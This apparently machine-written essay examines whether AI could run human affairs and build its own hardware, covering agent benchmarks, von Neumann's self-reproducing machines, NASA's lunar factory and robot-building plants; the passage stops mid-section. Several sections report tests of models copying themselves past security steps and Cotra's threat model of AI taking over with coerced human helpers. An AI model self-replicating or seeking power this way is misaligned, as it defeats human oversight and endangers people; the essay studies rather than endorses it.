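# Could AI run human affairs and manufacture itself? Automated management, automated production and self-replicating machines

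## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers and plan deliveries, but people still run the organisations that use them and build the hardware they need. Some researchers expect AI to take over running firms, logistics and governments, and building chips, power plants, factories and robots. Others think AI that builds its own hardware is many decades away and may never come.

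The claim combines three capacities. Managing means deciding what should happen, allocating money, materials and people, and telling somebody what to do next. Producing means doing physical work such as digging, welding, carrying, wiring and repairing. For an AI, reproducing means building the hardware it runs on, including the chips, their power supply and the machines that make both.

Automated management, automated production and self-replication do not necessarily occur together. An AI model with an email address and a bank account can hire staff and order stock without any robots, as some already do in a few trial shops. Robot arms in a car plant can weld bodies all night while human managers decide which model to build and when to stop. Neither the shop nor the plant is close to being able to make a chip. Self-replication is the most demanding of the three because it requires production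 across a very long chain of industries, though a human board could still decide how many chips to make. A well-run AI shop is therefore weak evidence about whether mining can be automated, and a factory with nobody on the floor is weak evidence about whether AI could run a ministry.

### Agents, AGI and full automation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as email, payments or code. A chatbot might answer a question about invoices, while an agent opens the accounts, finds the unpaid invoices and writes to the customers. Part of the difference comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and breaks a job into steps. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard set of software problems by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of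 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

Estimates of what agents can do in late 2026 depend a good deal on who picks the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Its update of 20 November puts the best models at about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At OpenAI, agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to company figures reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes gaps of this kind to benchmarks, which favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He is probably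 right that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in real work. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, and if they chose harder ones, the company's figures understate the improvement.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. OpenAI instead defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Wikipedia's definition requires a match with people on virtually all cognitive tasks. Words like "most" and "virtually all" are loose enough that two people can disagree about whether the same model qualifies. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, on whose puzzle benchmark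 Astra had just scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffolding, replied that a top score on the benchmark does not prove that a model is AGI, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* recounts.

If AGI means doing people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, Brockman's claim looks premature. The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on 240 real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, and professionals judge whether each result is as good as the freelancer's. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Astra passed on 20.8% of the jobs in the ranking of 10 November 2026. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2 from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, passed on 41.3%, up from 2.5% for the best model of October 2025. The top score has risen sharply, but the leading model still fell short on more than half the jobs. The test also leaves out conversations with the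 client and projects that run for months.

Full automation means that machines do every task needed for production, including the physical ones. AGI alone would not bring it about, because even if a model can design a power station, people or machines still have to pour the concrete.

### Ability and authority

Being able to run something is different from having the authority to run it. A model might plan a hospital's rota better than the manager does and still have no authority over it, because the board never gave it any. People can also give a system authority before it has been shown to do the job well.

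AISI staff examined more than 1,000 public connectors for finance, which are pieces of software that let an AI model use outside tools, and sorted them into five levels by how much the model may do alone. Older connectors mostly let the model read and analyse data, but between December 2024 and July 2025 a growing share of the new ones let it carry out transfers and trades. AISI worked from public listings and did not check that the connectors do what their publishers claim. The count is therefore evidence that developers are offering models permission to make financial transactions, but it doesn't measure how well the models handle money.

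AI companies have the opposite arrangement. Their agents write code, run experiments and in some projects propose ideas, while people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026. People keep this role partly because they are still better at judging which ideas are promising. Even if that changed, a laboratory's owners would still choose what it works on until they decided to let a machine choose, or until overruling the machine would cause losses they couldn't accept.

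### Copying a program and building a computer

A trained model is a file of numbers. If it has 50 billion of them at two bytes each, the file takes up 100 gigabytes, and a ten-gigabit network link can send it to another machine in 80 seconds. After a few more minutes for loading, there are two working copies. The second copy can run only if the other machine already has suitable chips, free memory and electricity. Copying the model doesn't add computers, so once copies have filled every chip they can reach, any further copies must share chips, and each runs slower.

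Security researchers usually mean software self-replication when they write about self-replication. AISI tests its component skills on 11 simplified tasks, such as passing an identity check at a financial service or buying computing time from a cloud provider. The best model's success rate in these controlled tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. AISI says models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several such steps in order without anybody noticing. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* of October 2026, stronger models have since completed the whole process of copying themselves in Anthropic's tests, with some of the security steps removed.

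A program that has spread to a thousand poorly guarded servers could be very hard to get rid of, which is why the tests matter. But spreading this way involves no manufacturing, and the program would still rely on people to replace failed drives and keep the power station running. A physical self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself from materials and parts that it finds or is given. For AI, that includes making the computer, from mining the quartz to manufacturing the chips.

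### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, sets out the strictest version of the claim in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She asks the reader to imagine that every human suddenly dies. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could then keep making more copies of itself indefinitely. The population includes its physical infrastructure: the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

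According to Cotra, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running, from the grid to the roofs over the servers, just to avoid powering down. To multiply, they could start with software, for instance by distilling themselves, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), construct buildings and add power. If they kept growing by factors of ten, they would also have to find new sources of energy and raw materials as the old ones were depleted, and deal with the heat and pollution from their industry.

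The definition covers deployment as well as skill. Suppose that AI could run power plants through robots but the utilities kept their human crews. If everyone then died, the AIs would have to build robots and get them to the plants before the grid failed. They might find some way round the problem, but they might well not. Cotra likes the definition this way. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to automate as fast as they can once the skills exist, and thinks that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important. (She puts self-sufficiency within ten years as more likely than not.)

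Cotra sets such a severe test because she is interested in whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everybody before they could maintain their own hardware would stop running when it failed, so they would need to be self-sufficient before they could cause human extinction and survive it. Humans could lose control earlier, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold and keep power over the world while people still did essential physical work for them.

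### How many people, and which ones

That makes the weaker forms of the claim at least as interesting. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a magazine interview with Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses relaxing the definition by asking how many people a given population of AIs would still need and how skilled those people would have to be. Cotra guesses that today's AI population would need tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map the whole production chain and track the number as it shrinks.

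The kind of people an AI needs matters as much as the number. An AI that needs a thousand semiconductor engineers depends on specialists who are hard to replace and who could refuse, but one that needs a thousand unskilled workers can recruit almost anyone. Cotra imagines unskilled workers who wear cameras on their heads and get instructions from the AI through earpieces. This is AI-directed human labour, meaning physical work that people do on instructions from AI systems. It combines automated management with human production.

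Lee is a sceptic, but he thinks an AI could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, if the people were willing. He hopes they would not be. He disputes how few people Cotra thinks this would take. She pictures millions of robots at work, with a few thousand people doing what remains. Lee answers that the remaining work is spread across too many places for so few people. Robots may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%, and the same is true of logging sites, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under houses. His own estimate is tens of millions of people, though he is not certain of it.

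Lee's argument is stronger as long as the leftover tasks stay scattered, because the number of people needed then depends on the number of sites and hardly falls as each site needs less human work. Cotra's low figure requires machines to automate whole sites, so that the remaining tasks are concentrated in a few places. She has good reason to care about the difference, because a mass refusal could stop AIs that need a million people, while AIs that need only a few hundred could rely on a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

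A later post on Planned Obsolescence instead measures each sector separately, by how far output would fall if all the people left. In farming it would fall by 100%, because tractors and combines multiply what a farmer can do but don't run without one. Cotra calls a sector adequate once the loss drops below 100%, so that machines alone produce something, however badly. The sector reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse.

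She applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole stack of chips, factories and power plants. She thinks research is already close to adequate, though it would be hard to tell because no company will dismiss its scientists to find out. She uses "full automation of AI R&D" much more loosely than the strict sense of full automation, to mean that a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. She admits that this threshold is arbitrary. It covers only research, so a company could reach it while people still did most of the work in the chip factories.

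### Butler's bee

The weakest form of the claim, that machines reproduce with human help, is more than 150 years old. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. He argued that people were creating their own successors. He expected machines to treat people well, much as people treat horses and dogs, for as long as the machines needed people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. He then imagined machines with their own reproductive organs, and recommended that humanity destroy every machine while it still could. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of the idea, recounts how the letter became part of a longer argument in Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

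In *Erewhon*, Butler argues that machines can have a reproductive system even though people make them. He compares them to red clover, which cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that red clover has no reproductive system. He sees no reason to treat machines differently because their go-between is human, though he grants that machines so far have no more than "the germ of a true reproductive system".

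The comparison overstates how much the machines of 1872 contributed to their own reproduction. A bee carries pollen without knowing how to make clover, whereas Victorian engineers supplied the design and the decisions as well as the labour. Cotra's workers with earpieces are much closer to the bee, since the AI would hold the plans and they would do the physical work.

Butler also saw that what reproduces need not be a single machine. He compared a complicated machine to a city or society, whose different members produce the next generation together rather than each copying itself. Modern industry works this way. A chip factory, for example, depends on lithography machines it does not make, and those machines need the rest of the factory to produce chips. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann took up the separate problem of whether one machine could contain everything needed to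 build another like itself.

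## How a machine can build a copy of itself

Von Neumann wanted to know whether logic allows a machine to build another one as complicated as itself. He answered the question in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). No engineer could have built the machine from his description.

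Two problems seemed to prevent a machine from building a copy of itself. The first is complexity. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and von Neumann observed that a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the product as well as rules for assembling it. If a machine always had to be more complicated than what it builds, each generation would be simpler than the one before. The second problem is that a machine that works from a stored plan also has to copy the plan. The plan would then have to include a plan of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

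### The constructor, the copier and the controller

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. It has three working units:

- The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description.
- The controller, C, switches the constructor and the copier on in the right order, joins the new machine to its description and cuts the pair loose.

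The description is a chain of rigid pieces that works like punched tape, in which a link with a side piece stands for 1 and a bare link for 0. If the tape describes a crane, the constructor builds a crane. For reproduction, von Neumann chose a tape, φ, that describes the three working units, A + B + C, but not the tape itself.

The machine starts as (A + B + C) + φ and copies itself in three steps:

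1. The controller starts the copier, which turns one description into three. The result is (A + B + C) + φ + φ + φ.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one description, uses it up and builds a new set of working units. The result is (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ + φ.
3. The controller attaches one description to the new units and releases them. There are now two complete machines, each of them (A + B + C) + φ.

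(In von Neumann's own telling the copier makes only two descriptions, so the parent gives away its last one and cannot reproduce again. Burks noted that a third copy solves this.)

The infinite regress disappears because the machine uses the description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it mark by mark, as a photocopier duplicates a page in any language. The tape therefore never needs to describe itself. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), say this double use removes the paradox. The argument isn't circular either, because von Neumann had specified a constructor and a copier that work on any description before he picked the one that describes them.

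Cells turned out to work in a similar way. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and in a separate process it copies the DNA for its offspring. Von Neumann gave his lectures more than three years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann also added a fourth unit, D, which can be any machine. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, the system makes a D each time it copies itself, so a replicating factory could also make useful goods. A random error in the part of the tape that describes D passes to later generations, while an error in the description of the other units usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann thought that above some minimum size, machines could build others more complicated than themselves. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but admitted he had no good estimate.

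A machine can copy itself without a stored description, though having one is convenient. The computer scientist Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that a machine could build a small inspector, send it over its own body to identify each part, and work from the inspector's report. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, reviews several replication schemes and recommends von Neumann's, which uses a stored description, for real hardware because it is simpler.

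Von Neumann wanted a version he could analyse rigorously, so at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam he moved the machine to an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. He never finished the design. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) described a full implementation on a slightly richer grid with 32 states. The machine's body takes up 6,329 squares and its tape 145,315, and one copy takes about 63 billion steps. At a thousand steps a second, a copy would take two years, so its designers published without having watched it reproduce. Modern software can complete a copy in minutes.

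### What the parts already contain

Von Neumann made the floating machine's task easier by assuming ready-made parts and putting off the question of fuel. He sketched eight kinds of part: four that handle signals, plus a girder, a muscle, a welder and a cutter. He told his audience that by assuming ready-made parts he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

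The choice of parts can make self-replication trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. Once the first robot is working, it takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts working too. Nearly all the work of making the second robot had already been done. A virus does something similar when it puts its DNA into a bacterium and the bacterium's machinery makes more viruses. At the other extreme would be a machine that could copy itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms.

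Freitas and Gilbreath suggest grading replicators by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the copying. They put von Neumann's grid machine at about a million bits, the human genome at about ten billion, and a factory that starts from lunar soil at up to a trillion. Specifying a 100-kilogram human body atom by atom from a random mixture of elements would take about 10²⁸ bits. The genome can be vastly shorter because an orderly environment supplies the rest. Anyone assessing a claim of self-replication therefore needs to know what the machine started from.

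### Closure

Closure is the share of what a replicating system needs that it makes or finds for itself. It comes in several kinds, and a system can do well on one and badly on another:

- Materials closure means that the system can dig up and refine every substance it uses, including the chemicals its own processes consume.
- Parts closure means that it can make every component of all its machines, including the machines that make components.
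- Energy closure means that it can generate enough power in the right form for all this work.
- Information closure means that it can direct the work without outside operators or computers.

A factory that can make every kind of bearing still fails to copy itself if it makes too few or makes them too slowly.

Even a small gap in closure requires large imports as the population grows. A 100-tonne system with 96% closure by mass needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. After ten doublings, one system has become 1,024, and the 1,023 new copies have required 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tonnes of imports. In general, a system of mass m with closure c needs m × (1 − c) × (2ⁿ − 1) of imports over n doublings.

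This saves a lot of shipping, because the machines make the other 98,208 tonnes themselves. But the tenth doubling alone takes 2,048 tonnes from the supplier, which has to double its deliveries each time the machines double. If it can ship no more than 400 tonnes per round, the population grows by at most 100 systems per round, however fast the machines work. Growth then changes from exponential to linear, and whoever controls the shipments can limit its rate.

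The missing few per cent are usually parts such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call them vitamin parts because the system needs only small amounts of them but cannot work without them. They are the hardest parts for the system to make itself, because even a small mass of them takes large, specialised equipment to produce. A chip plant would let the system make its own chips, but the plant needs pumps, lenses and pure gases, and each of those takes other machines to make.

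Whether this process ever ends depends on how many new kinds of part each addition requires. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part that it cannot yet make, and making each one requires r further new kinds on average. The total is 1,000 / (1 − r), which is 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r stayed at 1 or more, the list would never end. Freitas and Gilbreath report an argument that it must end, because all existing machines are made from a finite number of kinds of part by a finite number of operations. This is true, but the list could still be as long as the inventory of the whole industrial economy. They concede that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy".

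### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed design for a closed system is still the one NASA's team worked out at Santa Clara University in the summer of 1980. The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt paving, strip-mine the surrounding ground and carry the soil to a chemical plant. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and assembly robots would put them together under a canopy of solar cells. The seed would cover a disc 120 metres across and either grow outwards or build separate copies of itself.

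The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value for the seed's mass, partly because NASA could plausibly launch it. It also assumed that the seed would take one year to make its own mass in new machinery, after an initial year of unpacking. From these assumptions it estimated that the seed would need 63 to 146 tonnes of machinery and 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power, and it called these estimates crude. The assumed mass falls within the estimated range, so the numbers are consistent, but this doesn't show that the factory could copy itself in a year.

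The study is sometimes credited with 90–96% closure. That figure comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to replicate. For its own design, the team calculated only whether lunar soil contains enough of each chemical element. For an element n, the soil needed per kilogram of machine is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machine, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. The element with the highest Rₙ decides how much soil the factory must process.

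For example, a machine might need one gram of copper per kilogram of its mass. Lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed 93% recovery, so the factory must process about 75 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. If it processes only 10 kilograms, it gets 13% of the copper it needs. Yet if everything else is plentiful, its closure by mass is still 99.9%, even though it lacks most of the copper for its wiring.

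The team ran this calculation for three mixtures of elements. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry then used would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to reach full closure. A mixture of 28 elements needed 1,631 kilograms, and the team's own design, which used only 18, needed 45. All three passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. Going from 90% to full closure can therefore multiply the soil required by ten to a thousand, and the team concluded that importing 5–10% from Earth might well be cheaper. Its reference design aimed at full closure and had no definite list of imports, but the team named electronics, bearings and instruments as likely ones.

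The right elements still have to be made into parts. Silicon is abundant on the Moon, but turning it into processors takes a chip plant. The estimate of the plant's mass in an appendix to the study, about 7 tonnes, is based on a personal communication. One of today's most advanced lithography machines weighs more than the entire seed. A lunar factory could use cruder chips, but chip-making is still the weakest part of the design.

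The report says that output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years, but its own table shows that these are ten working years spread over twenty calendar years. Simple doubling gives only 51,200 tonnes a year by then. To reach a million, all existing factories must cooperate on each new one, so that N factories finish the next in 1/N of a year. If the work divides perfectly, output then grows by a factor of about 2.72 a year instead of 2.

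The team designed the factory for full autonomy because that was the harder problem, but said that workers on Earth could run the machines remotely or supervise the factory's computers. It judged full information closure possible in principle and partial closure more practical in the near term. *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA memorandum by Vontiesenhausen, set out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration, but NASA never built the factory.

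### What people have built

The summer study also proposed a series of increasingly difficult demonstrations, which is useful for judging existing replicators. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to make another copy to prove that the ability had been passed on. Next, the robot would also make useful products. Then it would have to make its own parts from only metal bars, ingots and sheets. Finally, it would get only ores and soil.

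Laboratory machines achieved the simplest form of self-copying, assembly from ready-made parts, early on. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden shapes that slid about in a tray when he shook it. Loose pieces stayed separate until he added a linked pair, after which others hooked together in the same way. In 2005 Saul Griffith and colleagues used electronic tiles floating on an air table, where a chain of five tiles copied its own sequence from loose ones. This was fairly close to von Neumann's idea of a machine that builds its copy from floating parts, but each tile already contained its electronics and latches.

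Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University described a more robot-like example in *Nature* in 2005. Their robots were stacks of 10-centimetre cubes that could swivel and grip one another with electromagnets. A stack of four built another stack of four in about two and a half minutes by picking up more cubes and putting them in place. The robots only stacked the cubes, each of which already had its motor, magnets, processor and program. People put fresh cubes at fixed pick-up points, and the table supplied the power.

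RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in the mid-2000s, makes parts but doesn't assemble them. It prints objects in layers of melted plastic filament, including many of its own brackets and fittings. In 2008 Bowyer and Vik Olliver completed a printer with plastic parts from an earlier one, and the new machine then printed a part for a third. By the project's count, early models could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. People bought the motors, metal rods, circuit boards and filament, and put the machine together by hand. RepRap spread quickly because thousands of people were willing to do this work, which makes it a good modern example of Butler's comparison with clover, which needs the bee to reproduce.

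Older machine tools could make a larger share of their own parts. A workshop with about a dozen different tools can make nearly all the components of those tools, provided that skilled people plan the cuts, load the metal and assemble the results. Fairly ordinary equipment can therefore reach high parts closure when people supply the information. Commercial robot factories also use machines for assembly, but they buy chips and metal, and their robots do not reproduce the whole plant.

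In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported that xenobots, swimming clumps of about 3,000 living frog cells, pushed loose frog stem cells in their dish into piles. Piles that were large enough grew into new swimming clumps. Using an evolutionary algorithm, the researchers found that C-shaped parents gathered cells better than round ones and kept the process going for more generations, though it still died out. Because the parts they supplied were living cells, complete with DNA and the machinery of metabolism, xenobots are closer to the robots with the missing fuses than their lifelike appearance suggests.

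None of these machines comes close to the top of NASA's ladder. They show that copying by assembly is easy when the parts are good enough, so the main obstacle is making the parts.

### Molecular replicators

One way to avoid needing the long list of industrial parts would be to build everything from molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed assemblers, molecular machines that would position reactive molecules and bond them together under computer control. A general assembler could make other assemblers, and large numbers of them could then make almost anything. Because atoms of a given kind are identical, assemblers would not need to grind bearings or check tolerances.

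Drexler also warned that replicators that could live on ordinary organic matter might spread uncontrollably and consume the biosphere. This scenario became known as "gray goo", a term he later regretted. In a 2004 paper, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators, since fixed factories fed with special chemicals would be more efficient. A runaway replicator would have to collect its own fuel and materials and carry all its own manufacturing equipment, and they thought somebody would have to build one deliberately. This makes an accident much less likely, but doesn't rule out someone building one as a weapon.

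The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that general assemblers were impossible. He said that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around the reaction site, which would take many manipulators, and that these would not fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would bond to the manipulator and not come off.

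Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that pick up single atoms. His machines would guide whole reactive molecules into place, and enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) already make precise products without such fingers. In their 2003 open letters, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry that works in water could not make steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his assemblers would work dry, with rigid parts to hold the molecules.

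Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's, because a ribosome is a machine that controls chemistry without gripping each atom. But ribosomes don't show that a dry machine could make a wide range of hard materials, and Smalley's doubts about that still count. Experimenters have made single bonds by positioning molecules with the tip of a scanning microscope, but they are still very far from building a machine that can make its own tip. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems might eventually perform. Molecular assemblers remain a proposal, so a forecast of self-replicating industry shouldn't depend on them.

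### Why a cell is not a chip factory

Living cells show that physical self-replication is possible. Many photosynthetic bacteria can grow from water, air, dissolved minerals and sunlight. They find or make everything they need and carry their own instructions, so they are a counterexample to any argument that complete closure is physically impossible.

A cell's closure also depends on its surroundings. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism then known to grow by itself in the laboratory. It needed so few because it imported many molecules it could not make from the rich broth it lived in.

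Cells are an imperfect model for industry because they make almost everything in the same way. A ribosome can make thousands of different proteins from the same 20 or so building blocks, including the proteins in new ribosomes, and it works in water at mild temperatures. No machine in a chip plant is this versatile. A lithography machine cannot make lenses, a lens polisher cannot purify gases, and the furnace that melts silicon runs at over 1,400 °C. Some algae build shells of silica, the main ingredient of glass, but no known organism refines silicon into the pure crystals that chips require. Evolution also had billions of years to find designs that could reproduce at every stage, whereas nobody has a complete description of the chip industry, let alone one that a machine could follow.

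The industrial economy is a closer precedent. It makes chips and all the machines that make chips. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that economies with people in them can replicate too, so industry on Earth already makes all the parts it needs. But people do much of the work and supply much of the know-how, and machines would have to take over both before a machine industry could replicate itself.

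## Factories and logistics that run with few people

In 2025 the world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 new ones, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The number in use grew by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones. China installed 354,000, or 59% of the new robots, followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with 36,219. More than 70% of China's new robots went to the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

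China's National Bureau of Statistics counted 635,056 industrial robots produced from January to July 2026, up 28.5% on the same months of 2025. That is more than the whole world installed in 2025 by the federation's count, so the bureau almost certainly uses a wider definition of industrial robot.

People still far outnumber robots in factories. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 people, according to a November notice in the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). South Korea has the highest ratio, with 1,066 per 10,000, or about one for every nine people. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed motion at a fixed spot, so even a plant with many robots needs a large staff. A modern car plant with 1,000 robots still employs 3,000 to 5,000 people, according to *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing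 Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026).

### A robot's route through the Liuzhou plant

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, that makes humanoid robots for industry. The company advertises the plant as "robots building robots". The planned capacity is 10,000 robots a year, with a finished robot leaving the line every ten minutes. The plant makes the Walker S series, which walks on two legs, and the Cruzr series, which rolls on wheels.

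Software already does most of the planning. Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* reports that a system UBTECH developed with the German company Siemens schedules work orders, directs materials to the stations and tracks each robot's quality by serial number. Engineers can test changes to the flow of materials on a full-scale digital model before anyone moves a machine. But engineers still design the robots, and UBTECH's managers still decide how many to build and which customers to supply.

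Most of the manufacturing happens before the parts reach Liuzhou. UBTECH relies on China's network of suppliers for components such as batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings and sensors. Pang Jianxin, a UBTECH vice president, said that without this network it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce complex components at a reasonable cost. The plant therefore has low closure, and its robots mostly handle parts that other factories made. Wheeled Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 robots unload pallets, stack goods and carry materials to the production line. This work fits the slogan best, since the robots belong to a family that the plant produces.

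Final assembly depends much more on people. UBTECH's equipment there includes collaborative arms (robot arms light and slow enough to work beside people), driverless carts, worktables that rotate to give access from every side, and power-assist manipulators, which normally carry the weight of a heavy part while a worker steers it into place. A humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, and the collaborative arms help workers drive them, according to *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that specialised machines and human workers still do much of the precise assembly, so the slogan does not mean that humanoids assemble other humanoids from start to finish.

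Each finished robot then undergoes more than four hours of tests and passes through a lit tunnel where its outer surfaces are checked. Driverless vehicles and forklifts take it to an automated store that holds 112 robots in 65 square metres. At full pace, the line would fill the empty store in less than 19 hours, so lorries would have to collect robots nearly every day.

The ten minutes are the planned interval between finished robots. As MixNews points out, each robot takes longer than that to build, but many are on the line at once. The tests alone take more than four hours, so at full pace at least 24 robots would be under test at any moment.

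The two advertised figures also suggest that UBTECH doesn't plan to run the line around the clock. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots would take 1,667 hours, which is one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days. Running day and night at that pace, the line would make more than 52,000 robots a year. UBTECH may expect shortages of parts or orders to limit production, or it may plan to work only one shift.

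UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work machines do without people, which is the figure needed to judge the slogan. The plant's capacity and pace don't show this, since a plant full of workers could also finish a robot every ten minutes, and both figures are design targets. In late November, 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* reported that the company planned to build and deliver more than 10,000 industrial humanoids over 2026 and 2027, but gave no count of the robots made at Liuzhou since the plant opened.

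Agile Robots, a company that grew out of German aerospace research, divides the work in much the same way at its Munich factory. Robots there assemble other robots, while people still build the hands and do the final assembly, according to *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026). A robot's hand packs motors, sensors and wiring into a small space, so it is among the hardest parts for another robot to assemble.

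### Lights-out factories

Some older factories came closer to running without people. A lights-out factory can run unattended, so it doesn't need lighting. The best-known example is a plant near Mount Fuji that the Japanese company FANUC ran from 2001. Robots there built about 50 robots every 24 hours and could reportedly work for as long as 30 days without supervision. A FANUC executive said the company also turned off the heating and air conditioning.

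Machine shops do the same on a smaller scale. In the afternoon, workers load metal blanks onto pallets and check the cutting tools. Overnight, a robot feeds the blanks into the machine tools one at a time, and sensors stop a machine if a tool breaks. In the morning, workers remove the finished parts and deal with whatever went wrong. The shop still needs people during the day, and it can run without them only until the blanks run out or something jams. FANUC extended that time from a night to a month, but self-sufficient AI would need factories that run indefinitely.

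Philips reached a more typical level of automation at its electric razor factory in Drachten, the Netherlands. When the *New York Times* visited in 2012, 128 robot arms worked there three shifts a day, every day of the year. The factory still had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a Philips plant in Zhuhai, China. Razors suit this kind of automation because they are small and rigid, and Philips sold enough of them to afford to build equipment for each step.

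Car makers have had more trouble automating. General Motors spent heavily on robots in the 1980s, and at its Hamtramck plant in Detroit some of the painting robots reportedly painted each other. In 2018 Tesla tried to automate nearly all assembly of its Model 3, fell far behind schedule, and removed a complicated network of conveyor belts. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". A car has thousands of parts in many variants, and a machine that fails at one step can hold up every step after it.

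### A humanoid on BMW's welding line

Humanoid robots are supposed to do the work that fixed machines don't cover, because they can use racks, aisles and tools designed for people. The most informative published trial used two Figure 02 robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina (Assembly Magazine, *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant*, 2025).

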